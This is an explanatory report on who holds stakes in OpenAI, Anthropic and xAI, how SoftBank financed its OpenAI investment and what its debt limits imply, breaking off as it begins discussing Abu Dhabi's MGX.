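# Sovereign and institutional investors in frontier AI labs, and how their exposure shapes lab strategy

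## Who owns shares in the frontier AI labs?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and xAI (maker of Grok and now owned by Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX) have grown largely on money from outside investors. Much of that money came from a few very large investors: the Japanese group SoftBank; state-backed funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore; and technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also sell the labs computing power.

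Some of these investors now depend on one lab for a good part of their wealth, income or borrowing capacity. People disagree about whether this exposure changes what the labs charge, how much computing capacity they build and how fast they develop new models. Much of the evidence is indirect, since it is easier to work out what an investor stands to gain than to find a decision the investor caused.

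### Why the labs need outside money

A lab has to pay for computing before it earns anything from it. Data centres take years to build, and their owners want customers to commit in advance. Labs therefore sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for the agreed capacity even if they don't use it. Under such contracts, Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites these figures from the company's final prospectus.

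About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, an average of $5.9 billion a month, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged less than half that, at about $2.7 billion a month, or $16.3 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Revenue is growing so quickly that the actual gap will be narrower than this comparison implies, but Anthropic had to sign the contracts before the growth came. An investor quoted in Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) called it "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. A lab risks turning customers away if it orders too little capacity and owing rent on idle chips if it orders too much.

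Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division train similar models, but each has a parent company that funds it from large advertising profits. Both parents have also borrowed for data centres, against the earnings of their whole businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, so every few months in recent years they have had to persuade investors to buy more of their shares.

### The investors and what they buy

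SoftBank, a conglomerate with businesses and shareholdings in many industries, has paid for its OpenAI shares partly with borrowed money. Sovereign wealth funds, such as GIC of Singapore and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), are investment funds owned by states. MGX of Abu Dhabi is a newer kind of sovereign fund. According to Semafor, the state fund Mubadala and the AI group G42 launched it in 2024, and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates chairs it. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, is a similar state-backed investor.

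Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are supplier-investors. They own shares in a lab and also sell it chips or cloud computing, so some of the money they invest comes back as sales. Pension funds and mutual funds invest ordinary people's savings and usually take small stakes. All these kinds of investor can take part in the same funding round. Investors in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025 included GIC, the Canadian pension fund Ontario Teachers' and the mutual-fund manager Fidelity, along with venture capital firms and hedge funds (Anthropic, 2025).

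Investors in frontier AI labs seldom buy ordinary shares. In most funding rounds they buy preferred shares, whose holders normally get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or fails. SoftBank's preferred shares in OpenAI convert automatically to ordinary shares if OpenAI lists on a stock market, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares.

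### OpenAI's March 2026 round, promised and paid

OpenAI's largest round shows how far a headline total can differ from cash in hand. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, OpenAI announced $110 billion from three investors: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The round closed on 31 March with $122 billion of "committed capital" (OpenAI, 2026). SoftBank led it with MGX, the investment firms a16z, D. E. Shaw Ventures and TPG, and accounts advised by the fund manager T. Rowe Price. Microsoft took part again, as did Temasek, a Singaporean state investor, and the University of California's investment office. Individuals bought more than $3 billion through their banks. The investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied about $12 billion, a tenth of the total.

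The three anchor investors bought at a price that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Adding the $122 billion raised gives a post-money valuation of $852 billion, so a $30 billion investment buys about 3.5% of the company.

A commitment is a promise to provide money, sometimes at a later date or only if certain conditions are met. SoftBank split its $30 billion into three instalments of $10 billion, due on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. According to the text of Amazon's filing as reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, Amazon had to buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March, and its promise of the rest would lapse if it had not invested the money by the end of 2028. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that the remaining $35 billion depended on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. So when OpenAI announced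 the $122 billion round, Amazon and SoftBank were due to hand over $25 billion of the $80 billion they had pledged.

The rest came in over six months. Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion in July, although OpenAI had not listed. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) notes that Amazon's filing does not identify the milestones that released the money. At the end of June, just before SoftBank's second instalment, Amazon and SoftBank had together paid $38.7 billion, still less than half. Nvidia and SoftBank each made their last $10 billion payment around the start of October. IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), citing The Information, reports that this brought the three anchors' payments to about 90% of the round.

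Nearly all of this round turned into cash, but announcements at an earlier stage are less reliable. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia's $30 billion investment replaced a letter of intent for $100 billion. Counting the letter as funding would have overstated Nvidia's investment by $70 billion.

SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13%. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, have larger stakes. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's at 27% and the Foundation's at 26%, but those figures date from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and every sale of new shares dilutes the older stakes. If the March round diluted all existing holders equally, Microsoft's stake fell to about 23% and the Foundation's to about 22%, not counting whatever Microsoft bought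 in that round. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at about 5%. Dividing Amazon's investment by OpenAI's valuation gives nearly 6%, and the difference may come from how one counts shares that OpenAI has promised but not yet issued. A further round in the autumn, reportedly $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, would have reduced each existing stake by less than one per cent of its size.

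### Anthropic's two rounds and its present owners

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the round, and MGX was one of the co-leaders. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The American investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led that round, and GIC was one of six co-leaders. MGX and Temasek bought shares, as did Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

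The May total included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon, so new commitments came to $50 billion. Adding up the year's announcements would count the $15 billion twice.

OpenAI and Anthropic named state funds in these announcements but did not say how much each invested. The size of Anthropic's rounds puts a rough limit on each fund's stake. The February round bought about 7.9% of the company. The May round bought about 6.7%, shared among more than thirty investors. A fund such as GIC or MGX may well hold billions of dollars of Anthropic stock, but its stake is probably a few per cent at most.

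Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% after the company's stock-market listing, according to the final prospectus of November 2026, as Lichtenberg reports. Both own non-voting shares, a class that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as belonging mainly to strategic business partners. At the listing price of $83, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion. Google had invested about $23 billion and then bought another $10 billion of shares at the listing, in a $26 billion private sale that also included Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip maker TSMC.

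These percentages depend on which shares are counted. Press reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion at the listing price, which would make Amazon's $161 billion stake less than 11% of the company. That is consistent with the 14.6% figure only if the $1.5 trillion includes shares that employees and noteholders may receive later, while the 14.6% counts only existing shares. Amazon, itself a noteholder, can convert its remaining notes only while its stake is at or below 12%. Its 14.6% stake already exceeds that limit, which it chose not to waive for the listing. Full conversion would raise the stake to 23.6%. Google also has a ceiling of 15%, according to court documents cited in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026).

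### How a funding round becomes an investor's profit

An unlisted company has no daily share price, so an investor reports its stake at fair value, an estimate of what the stake is worth. SoftBank makes a new estimate every quarter and records any change as a gain or loss. Amazon has to revalue its Anthropic stake when a significant financing provides a new reference price, as The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* explains. It did so after the February round and booked $16.8 billion of non-cash, pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. According to Nolan, Amazon's accounts for that quarter valued the stake at $74.2 billion, compared with about $8 billion invested by then.

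The same rise in price appears as a loss in the lab's own accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. It attributed $72.4 billion of this to changes in the fair value of convertible notes and similar instruments. As Anthropic's share price rose, the shares it might have to give noteholders became more valuable too. Everything else, including computing and salaries, produced a loss of about $8.3 billion.

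### xAI and SpaceX

Outside stakes in xAI are harder to measure because its investors now hold shares in SpaceX, a much larger company. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX. MGX joined the same round, and QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and the Saudi company Kingdom Holding had invested in December 2024. HUMAIN called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI. Its stake in SpaceX can hardly be significant, because $3 billion is less than 0.2% of the $1.77 trillion at which Hancock expected SpaceX to list in June 2026. Even a stake worth several times that amount would be below 1%. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) cites an August 2026 regulatory filing showing that Nvidia also owns SpaceX shares.

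The main outside holders of the three labs, with the OpenAI Foundation for comparison, are these:

| Lab | Holder | Money put in | Date | Approximate stake | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Not stated | Stake as of October 2025 | 27%, or about 23% after the March 2026 round | Press: Pritchard; second figure calculated |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Not stated | Stake as of October 2025 | 26%, or about 22% after the March 2026 round | Press: Pritchard; second figure calculated |
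| OpenAI | SoftBank | $64.6 billion | September 2024 to October 2026 | 13% | Company statement: SoftBank Group |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $50 billion | March to July 2026 | 5% | Sum from a filing, via Shopifreaks; stake from press: Lee |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | $30 billion | Complete by October 2026 | 3.5% | Press: IT之家; stake calculated |
| OpenAI | MGX, Temasek | Not stated | March 2026 | Not stated | Company statement: OpenAI |
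| Anthropic | Amazon | $18 billion | 2023 to June 2026 | 14.6% | Filings, via EconoTimes and Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Google | $33 billion | Up to November 2026 | 13.4% | Stake from a filing, sum from press: Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | $10 billion committed, plus shares bought at the listing | Late 2025; November 2026 | Not stated | Press: Nolan |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $5 billion committed, plus shares bought at the listing | Late 2025; November 2026 | Not stated | Press: Nolan |
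| Anthropic | GIC, MGX, Temasek | Not stated | May 2026 and earlier rounds | Probably a few per cent each at most | Company statement: Anthropic; stake inferred |
| xAI/SpaceX | HUMAIN | $3 billion | February 2026 | Below 1% of SpaceX | Press: Hancock; stake inferred |
| xAI/SpaceX | QIA, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding | Not stated | December 2024 | Not stated | Press: Hancock |
| xAI/SpaceX | Nvidia | Not stated | August 2026 filing | Not stated | Filing, via Dina |

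MGX and Nvidia hold shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Temasek hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and QIA in Anthropic and xAI. Economists use the term common ownership when one investor holds shares in several competitors. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, interprets the technology groups' stakes as hedges that would pay off if a rival's models turned out better than their own. This is an inference from the pattern of holdings, but it is plausible for Google and Amazon, which sell models that compete with Claude. It fits SoftBank poorly, because SoftBank has concentrated its money on OpenAI and had to borrow to do so.

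## How did SoftBank pay for its stake in OpenAI, and what could force it to sell?

SoftBank started buying OpenAI shares in September 2024 and made its latest payment in October 2026. It raised the money by selling older investments and, increasingly, by borrowing. Some of the loans could require it to pay cash at short notice. Because SoftBank's wealth is mostly in shares, it would then have to sell some of them or borrow again.

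### The purchases

SoftBank spent $2.2 billion on OpenAI in the financial year that ended in March 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026). On 31 March 2025 it committed up to $40 billion more, part of which other investors would supply. SoftBank made the full amount conditional on a restructuring of OpenAI. It paid $7.5 billion that April and $22.5 billion on 26 December, after the restructuring was complete. The co-investors put in $11 billion, and SoftBank's stake after the December payment was about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank's figure for its OpenAI purchases in the year to March 2026 is $2.4 billion higher than its April and December payments combined and includes some indirect purchases.

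In February 2026, SoftBank committed $30 billion to OpenAI in three instalments of $10 billion. This raised its stake only from 11% to 13%, because OpenAI had become much more expensive and the round would have diluted SoftBank's 11% to about 9.4% if it had bought nothing. SoftBank has since completed the commitment, as 金融界's *AI豪赌遭反噬！数据中心项目减记及科技股持仓走软拖累下 软银(SFTBY.US)Q2巨亏71亿美元* (2026) reported in November, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion.

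### What SoftBank sold

In October 2025 SoftBank sold its entire Nvidia stake for $5.83 billion. It planned to put part of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). Even the whole sum would have covered less than a fifth of the $30 billion SoftBank paid OpenAI that year.

SoftBank also reduced its stake in the phone company T-Mobile US. In June 2025 the stake was worth ¥2.2 trillion, after subtracting the borrowing tied to it. A year later SoftBank had 10 million shares left, worth ¥0.27 trillion, and had borrowed against all of them. That drop is too large to be explained by any plausible fall in the share price, so SoftBank must have sold most of the holding. Between April and June 2026 it sold another $2 billion of listed shares.

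The American Bazaar (2026) describes SoftBank as selling assets to fund its investment in OpenAI. That fits the period as a whole, but particular sales are hard to match to particular payments because SoftBank was also buying chip and robotics businesses and paying for data centres.

### The bridge loan and its replacements

In 2025, SoftBank used a bridge loan to invest in OpenAI. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower plans to repay with longer-term financing or asset sales. In the spring of 2026, SoftBank still owed $5.5 billion of that loan, plus $6.5 billion it had borrowed to buy the chip designer Ampere. It repaid both by the end of June.

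By then SoftBank had a much bigger loan, a $40 billion bridge loan it signed on 27 March 2026 with JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Japan's three largest banks. The loan was unsecured and due by 25 March 2027, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). More than thirty institutions eventually took part. The Next Web (2026) called it the largest dollar loan in SoftBank's history.

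Because the loan was unsecured, a fall in the price of OpenAI or any other holding did not by itself entitle the banks to more cash. The danger was that SoftBank had less than a year to raise the money to repay the loan. If it had been unable to raise that money in the markets, it would have had to sell assets on whatever terms it could get.

On 1 April SoftBank borrowed $10 billion under the agreement to pay the first tranche, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It borrowed another $10 billion on 1 July for the second. It also drew $10 billion in the spring, which the agreement allowed it to spend on general corporate purposes. In total, it drew $30 billion of the $40 billion. It had repaid $3.6 billion by the end of June. In September it notified the banks that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion on the 15th, six months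 early, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026).

SoftBank could do this because it had raised $56.5 billion between July and September, more than in any earlier quarter. 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, lists the main borrowings:

- a bank loan of $11.87 billion;
- $10 billion of dollar bonds;
- ¥1 trillion (about $6.3 billion) of yen bonds;
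- $5 billion more borrowed against shares in Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank controls.

In August, SoftBank took out a $10 billion loan linked to OpenAI's shares. The loan most likely paid for the third tranche as well, because that tranche fell due in October, after SoftBank had given notice on the bridge loan.

SoftBank arranged the two-year bank loan in early September. About twenty banks committed money, and SoftBank got more than the $10 billion it first sought, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Outlook Business reported that the interest rate, as first proposed, was 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. With US short-term rates near 3.7%, SoftBank would pay about 6.4% a year, or some $760 million. The reports describe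 an ordinary term loan, so the main pressure on SoftBank comes in September 2028, when it has to repay or replace the loan.

Some of the yen bonds probably went to Japanese households. In August, Webull carried a report that SoftBank was planning a record ¥1 trillion issue for retail investors. SoftBank has sold ¥10.6 trillion of bonds to individuals over two decades and had redeemed ¥5.4 trillion of them by June 2026. Savers who hold these bonds are helping to finance the OpenAI stake, but they earn a fixed rate of interest whatever the shares turn out to be worth.

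SoftBank removed the March 2027 deadline by replacing the bridge loan, but it took on at least $15 billion of debt (the August loan and the extra borrowing against Arm). Unlike the bridge loan's lenders, these lenders can ask for money when share prices fall.

### Borrowing against OpenAI shares

A margin loan is secured by shares, and if their value falls far enough, the borrower must add collateral or repay early. SoftBank has for years borrowed this way against its shares in Arm and in SoftBank Corp., its listed Japanese phone company. Its financing subsidiaries borrow about 20 to 40% of the pledged shares' value at the outset. The lenders have a claim only on those shares, so in the worst case SoftBank would lose them but not its other assets.

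OpenAI's shares are harder to borrow against than Arm's. Arm's shares trade every day, so a bank can see when their value is falling too close to the size of the loan and can sell them. OpenAI's share price changes when the company raises money, and funding rounds may be months apart. A bank that seized a large block of OpenAI shares would also have to find a private buyer. By then the last published price may be too high, because investors tend to stop buying unlisted shares at the old price well before anyone publishes a new one.

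SoftBank's first attempt to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares stalled. In early July 2026 it reopened the talks and offered the banks a corporate guarantee, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*. *SoftBank renews talks for $10 billion loan using OpenAI stake* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that the guarantee was meant to ease lenders' worries about valuations in private markets. It lets a bank rely on SoftBank's overall ability to repay instead of OpenAI's valuation. A loan without a guarantee would have limited SoftBank's loss if OpenAI did badly, so offering one was a substantial concession. The banks' reluctance suggests that they would not lend $10 billion against OpenAI's shares alone.

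SoftBank signed the loan on 5 August. *软银集团100亿美元贷款协议* (赛道趋势合集, 2026) reports that the borrower is a wholly owned subsidiary of Vision Fund 2, the SoftBank fund that holds the OpenAI shares, and that the lead lenders included Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho and the investment firm Apollo. The July reports describe what SoftBank offered, so the signed contract likely includes the guarantee, but this is not certain.

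Accounts of what secures the loan differ. Hoffman (2026), in *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets*, wrote that the OpenAI stake serves as collateral, and Business Standard called it a margin loan backed by the stake. Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, reports more precisely that the collateral is the borrower's cash account and that SoftBank did not formally pledge the shares. But the borrower may have to add cash or repay the loan if the OpenAI preferred shares named in the contract lose a significant part of their value.

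Singh's version is probably right. SoftBank calls the deal a "financing agreement using OpenAI shares", whereas it describes its Arm loans as secured by shares. The report carried by Webull says the August loan is secured by OpenAI shares, but it also says the loan's terms may require more cash collateral or early repayment.

Under an ordinary margin loan, the banks could take the pledged shares and sell them, but here they can demand cash, up to the $10 billion they lent, and SoftBank can decide where to get it. A fall in OpenAI's value could therefore force SoftBank to sell assets, though not necessarily its OpenAI shares. The clearest trigger would be a funding round at a lower price, because it would publicly reset the value of the shares. SoftBank therefore has more reason than an ordinary shareholder to avoid such a round.

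### How far OpenAI could fall before SoftBank broke its own limit

SoftBank measures its debt by its loan-to-value ratio (LTV), its adjusted net debt divided by the value of the shares and other investments it holds. Its policy is to keep LTV below 25% in normal times and below 35% even in an emergency. The policy also requires it to hold enough cash to redeem two years' worth of bonds.

Suppose SoftBank's holdings are worth 100, its net debt is 20 and OpenAI makes up 30 of the 100. LTV is then 20%. It reaches 25% when the holdings fall to 80, since 20 is a quarter of 80. If nothing else changes, OpenAI has to lose 20 of its 30, or two thirds of its value. As a formula:

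fall in OpenAI = (1 − LTV ÷ 25%) ÷ OpenAI's share of holdings

A fall in Arm's value would also reduce this margin. If Arm makes up 40 of the 100 in holdings and loses a quarter of its value, the holdings fall by 10. A fall of only a third in OpenAI's value would then take LTV to 25%.

Those proportions resemble SoftBank's position in the winter of 2025–26. LTV fell from 20.6% at the end of December to 13.0% at the end of June, even though SoftBank borrowed heavily in between, because Arm's share price rose. SoftBank's Arm holding, after subtracting loans against it, went from ¥19.1 trillion to ¥49.9 trillion in three months. SoftBank calculates that Arm's rise lowered LTV by 7.6 percentage points in that quarter, while the investment in OpenAI added 2.6 points and spending on power and data centres added 1.6. If Arm's price had not changed, LTV would have been above 20% again.

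SoftBank lost much of the gain within five weeks. Arm fell from $354.57 a share on 30 June to $274.58 on 5 August, and the value of SoftBank's holdings dropped from ¥83.1 trillion to ¥69.0 trillion. Its net debt was about ¥10.7 trillion, so its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) rose to about 15.5% without any new borrowing.

The estimates below extend these figures to the end of September by adding the July tranche, and to October by adding the last one. Each tranche adds $10 billion to the holdings and $10 billion to net debt, whether SoftBank pays from a loan or from cash. The estimates keep Arm's share price and the exchange rate at their 5 August levels.

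| Date | Net debt (¥ trillion) | Holdings (¥ trillion) | LTV | OpenAI's share of holdings | LTV if OpenAI were worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | 10.8 | 83.1 | 13.0% | 18% | 15.8% |
| 5 August 2026 | 10.7 | 69.0 | 15.5% | 20% | 19.5% |
| End of September 2026 (estimate) | 12.3 | 70.6 | 17.4% | 22% | 22.4% |
| After the October tranche (estimate) | 13.9 | 72.2 | 19.2% | 24% | 25.2% |

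The first two rows are based on SoftBank Group's figures, and the last two columns are calculated in every row. On the September estimate, OpenAI could lose all its value without taking SoftBank over 25%. After the October tranche, OpenAI would have to lose about 97% of its value to take SoftBank to that level. SoftBank's position is much safer than the one in the simple example, mainly because OpenAI is a smaller part of its holdings.

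Arm, however, makes up about half of SoftBank's holdings. If Arm fell by another fifth from its August price, a fall of only about half in OpenAI's value would bring SoftBank to the limit. If Arm fell by a third, a fall of about 20% in OpenAI would be enough. SoftBank bears the whole loss when Arm's price falls, because the loans against the Arm shares do not shrink. SoftBank would also reach the limit if everything it owns fell by 23%, and its holdings fell by 17% between 30 June and 5 August. Arm and OpenAI are likely to fall together, since investors value both on the expectation that demand for AI computing will keep growing.

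The estimates leave out the $5.4 billion that SoftBank was still planning in August to spend on ABB's robotics business and the $3.1 billion it planned to spend on the investment firm DigitalBridge. They also leave out the possible gain from OpenAI's autumn round, which sources quoted by 凤凰网 put at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that price SoftBank's stake would be worth about $160 billion, and the October LTV would be about 17% rather than 19%. With net debt of ¥13.9 trillion, SoftBank would still reach its LTV limit if its holdings fell to about ¥55 trillion. The higher valuation would let the holdings fall further before reaching that point, but only if SoftBank didn't borrow more against the gain.

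SoftBank also defines LTV in a way that makes it look somewhat lower. It subtracts margin loans from both its debt and its holdings, reasoning that the lenders can claim only the pledged shares, and counts only half of its hybrid bonds, which rank below its other debts, as debt. Without these adjustments, the June figure was 18.5% instead of 13.0%. SoftBank will probably treat the August loan similarly, because Vision Fund 2 finances itself separately from the parent company, and would then report an October LTV closer to 17% than 19%. This treatment would be hard to defend if the parent has guaranteed the loan, because the banks could then collect from the parent.

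### The gains so far

SoftBank has a $45 billion gain on OpenAI, all of it so far on paper. At the end of March 2026, it valued its stake at $79.6 billion, having paid $34.6 billion, according to Quartz (2026). At the end of June, the figures were $89.6 billion and $44.6 billion. At the end of September, they were $99.6 billion and $54.6 billion, Singh reports. The gain stayed the same because SoftBank valued each new tranche at what it had just paid and did not revalue its older shares, as OpenAI had set no new price since the spring round.

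In the quarter from July to September 2025, SoftBank recorded a gain of ¥2.16 trillion on OpenAI. More than half of that, ¥1.18 trillion, came from shares it had not yet bought. Its March 2025 commitment gave it the right to buy more of OpenAI on terms agreed then. As OpenAI's value rose, so did the value of that right, and SoftBank booked the increase as profit before it paid the $22.5 billion for the shares in December.

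In the year to March 2026, SoftBank's Vision Fund business gained about $46 billion on its investments, almost entirely from OpenAI. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026) noted in May that gains on other investments were weak and that SoftBank was relying increasingly on OpenAI.

SoftBank led the spring round, so it helped set the price behind these gains. There is no sign that it overpaid for new shares to raise the value of its old ones, though an investor in its position could in principle do so. Amazon and Nvidia bought at the same price, and neither had a large older stake like SoftBank's to protect.

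When OpenAI has no new valuation, SoftBank's results depend on its other investments and businesses. From April to June 2026, a gain of ¥1.33 trillion on Intel shares kept it in profit. From July to September it lost ¥1.12 trillion, when analysts had expected a profit of ¥129 billion. 金融界 attributes the loss to a $3.7 billion charge on American data-centre equipment and to falling share prices, including Arm's. Arm's share price cannot have contributed, because SoftBank consolidates Arm as a subsidiary and does not count changes in its share price as profit or loss. A fall in Arm's share price instead raises SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio (LTV), so SoftBank's profits do not reflect changes in the market value of the investment that matters most to its borrowing.

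### What lenders and rating agencies think

The Next Web reported in March 2026 that credit rating agencies were growing nervous about the pace and size of SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. S&P rates SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade. Its outlook, which signals where the rating may go next, was negative until 16 July, when S&P changed it to stable. The Japanese agency JCR rates SoftBank higher, at A, but its outlook was still negative in early August.

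S&P changed its outlook two weeks after Arm's shares had reached their end-of-June price, and before the $10 billion August loan, the September bank loan and the large bond sales. The change therefore isn't good evidence that S&P approved of all that borrowing. But SoftBank raised more in September than it had asked for, so banks were still willing to lend to the company as a whole.

Shareholders have been less calm. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on 14 September, just after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public this year. Even after rising 14% on 10 November, they had lost almost half their value since early June. Other AI shares fell too, so worries about SoftBank's debts can explain only part of the decline.

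### The critics' case and SoftBank's reply

Hoffman objects that SoftBank has borrowed against a stake it partly bought with loans from many of the same banks. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, did something similar with the group's holdings in Alibaba and Yahoo, but those were profitable businesses. OpenAI needs to raise money from investors and can't send SoftBank any. Borrowing twice on one asset is fairly common in finance, but it becomes dangerous when the asset produces no income, because the borrower has to find other money to pay the interest.

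Singh worries that SoftBank depends on OpenAI in too many ways. OpenAI is its largest recent investment, the source of most of its reported gains, the reference point for a loan and the future tenant of data centres that SoftBank's energy subsidiary is building. If OpenAI struggled, the stake would lose value, the banks could ask for cash and the data centres could lose their customer, all in the same few months. Of these risks, the loan-to-value ratio (LTV) measures only the fall in the stake's value.

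SoftBank responds that it has plenty of room: its financial policy has not changed, its LTV is well below 25%, it spreads its borrowing over many banks and bond markets, and 69% of its holdings in June were listed shares. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, suggested in August that an LTV of 13% might be too conservative, according to a report carried by Webull. In SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review* (2026), Goto presents the commitment to OpenAI as part of a strategy that also covers chips, infrastructure and robotics.

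The reply is more convincing on LTV than on cash. At the end of June, SoftBank had a cash position of ¥2.3 trillion ($14 billion), including an unused credit line of ¥0.5 trillion. That comfortably met its rule of holding enough to cover the next two years of bond redemptions, which came to ¥1.5 trillion. But the rule doesn't include bank loans. SoftBank also owed $16.4 billion on the bridge loan, more than its entire cash position, and it borrowed another $10 billion the next morning. Repaying the bridge loan early solved that problem for now.

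Interest is the more lasting pressure to sell. SoftBank's finance costs more than doubled from a year earlier to ¥462 billion between July and September, or about ¥1.8 trillion a year. The figure covers the whole group, though the parent company accounted for about four fifths of interest in the previous quarter. Reuters, as relayed by 凤凰网, judged that the borrowing might deserve more attention than the data-centre charge, because SoftBank needs its assets to rise by more than the interest it pays. A rise of about 2.6% a year in its holdings would cover the interest on paper, but SoftBank has to pay the banks in cash. Between April and June the parent company received about ¥0.1 trillion in interest and dividends and paid out about ¥0.3 trillion in interest, dividends and taxes. It has to fill that gap every quarter with new loans or asset sales.

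### What SoftBank would sell first

If Singh's account of the August loan is correct, none of the loans described here gives a bank the right to sell SoftBank's OpenAI shares. Breaking the 25% limit wouldn't force SoftBank to sell either, because the limit is its own policy. But it would probably damage SoftBank's credit ratings and make new loans more expensive, which matters because SoftBank keeps borrowing to replace old loans.

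If SoftBank did need cash quickly, its OpenAI shares would be awkward to sell. It would have to find buyers for unlisted shares at a time when OpenAI was probably in trouble, and a low price would reduce the value of the shares it kept. SoftBank's listed holdings other than Arm would be easier to sell. They were worth about ¥7 trillion ($45 billion) in June, enough to repay both the August loan and the September bank loan twice over, although Intel and several other holdings have since lost value.

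After that, SoftBank would have to sell Arm shares. At the August price its stake was worth about $250 billion, far more than it is ever likely to need. But SoftBank owns roughly 90% of Arm, so other investors hold only about $28 billion of the shares. For SoftBank to raise $20 billion, they would have to increase their holdings by about 70%. The sale would almost certainly lower the share price, which would reduce the value of SoftBank's remaining stake and raise its LTV.

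## What do sovereign wealth funds want from the labs?

SoftBank needs its OpenAI shares to rise because it has lenders to pay. A state-owned fund wants its shares to rise too, but the government behind it may also want data centres at home, a supply of advanced chips, access to new models or better relations with Washington. These aims matter far more to some funds than to others. Singapore's GIC behaves much like a large pension fund, while Abu Dhabi's MGX and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN work alongside governments that are trying to build their own AI industries.

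### MGX of Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT launched, because it wanted an investment company devoted to AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its founders were the state fund Mubadala and G42, which builds AI systems and data centres. MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He therefore has a say in which labs the fund backs and in how the country handles American worries about its technology.

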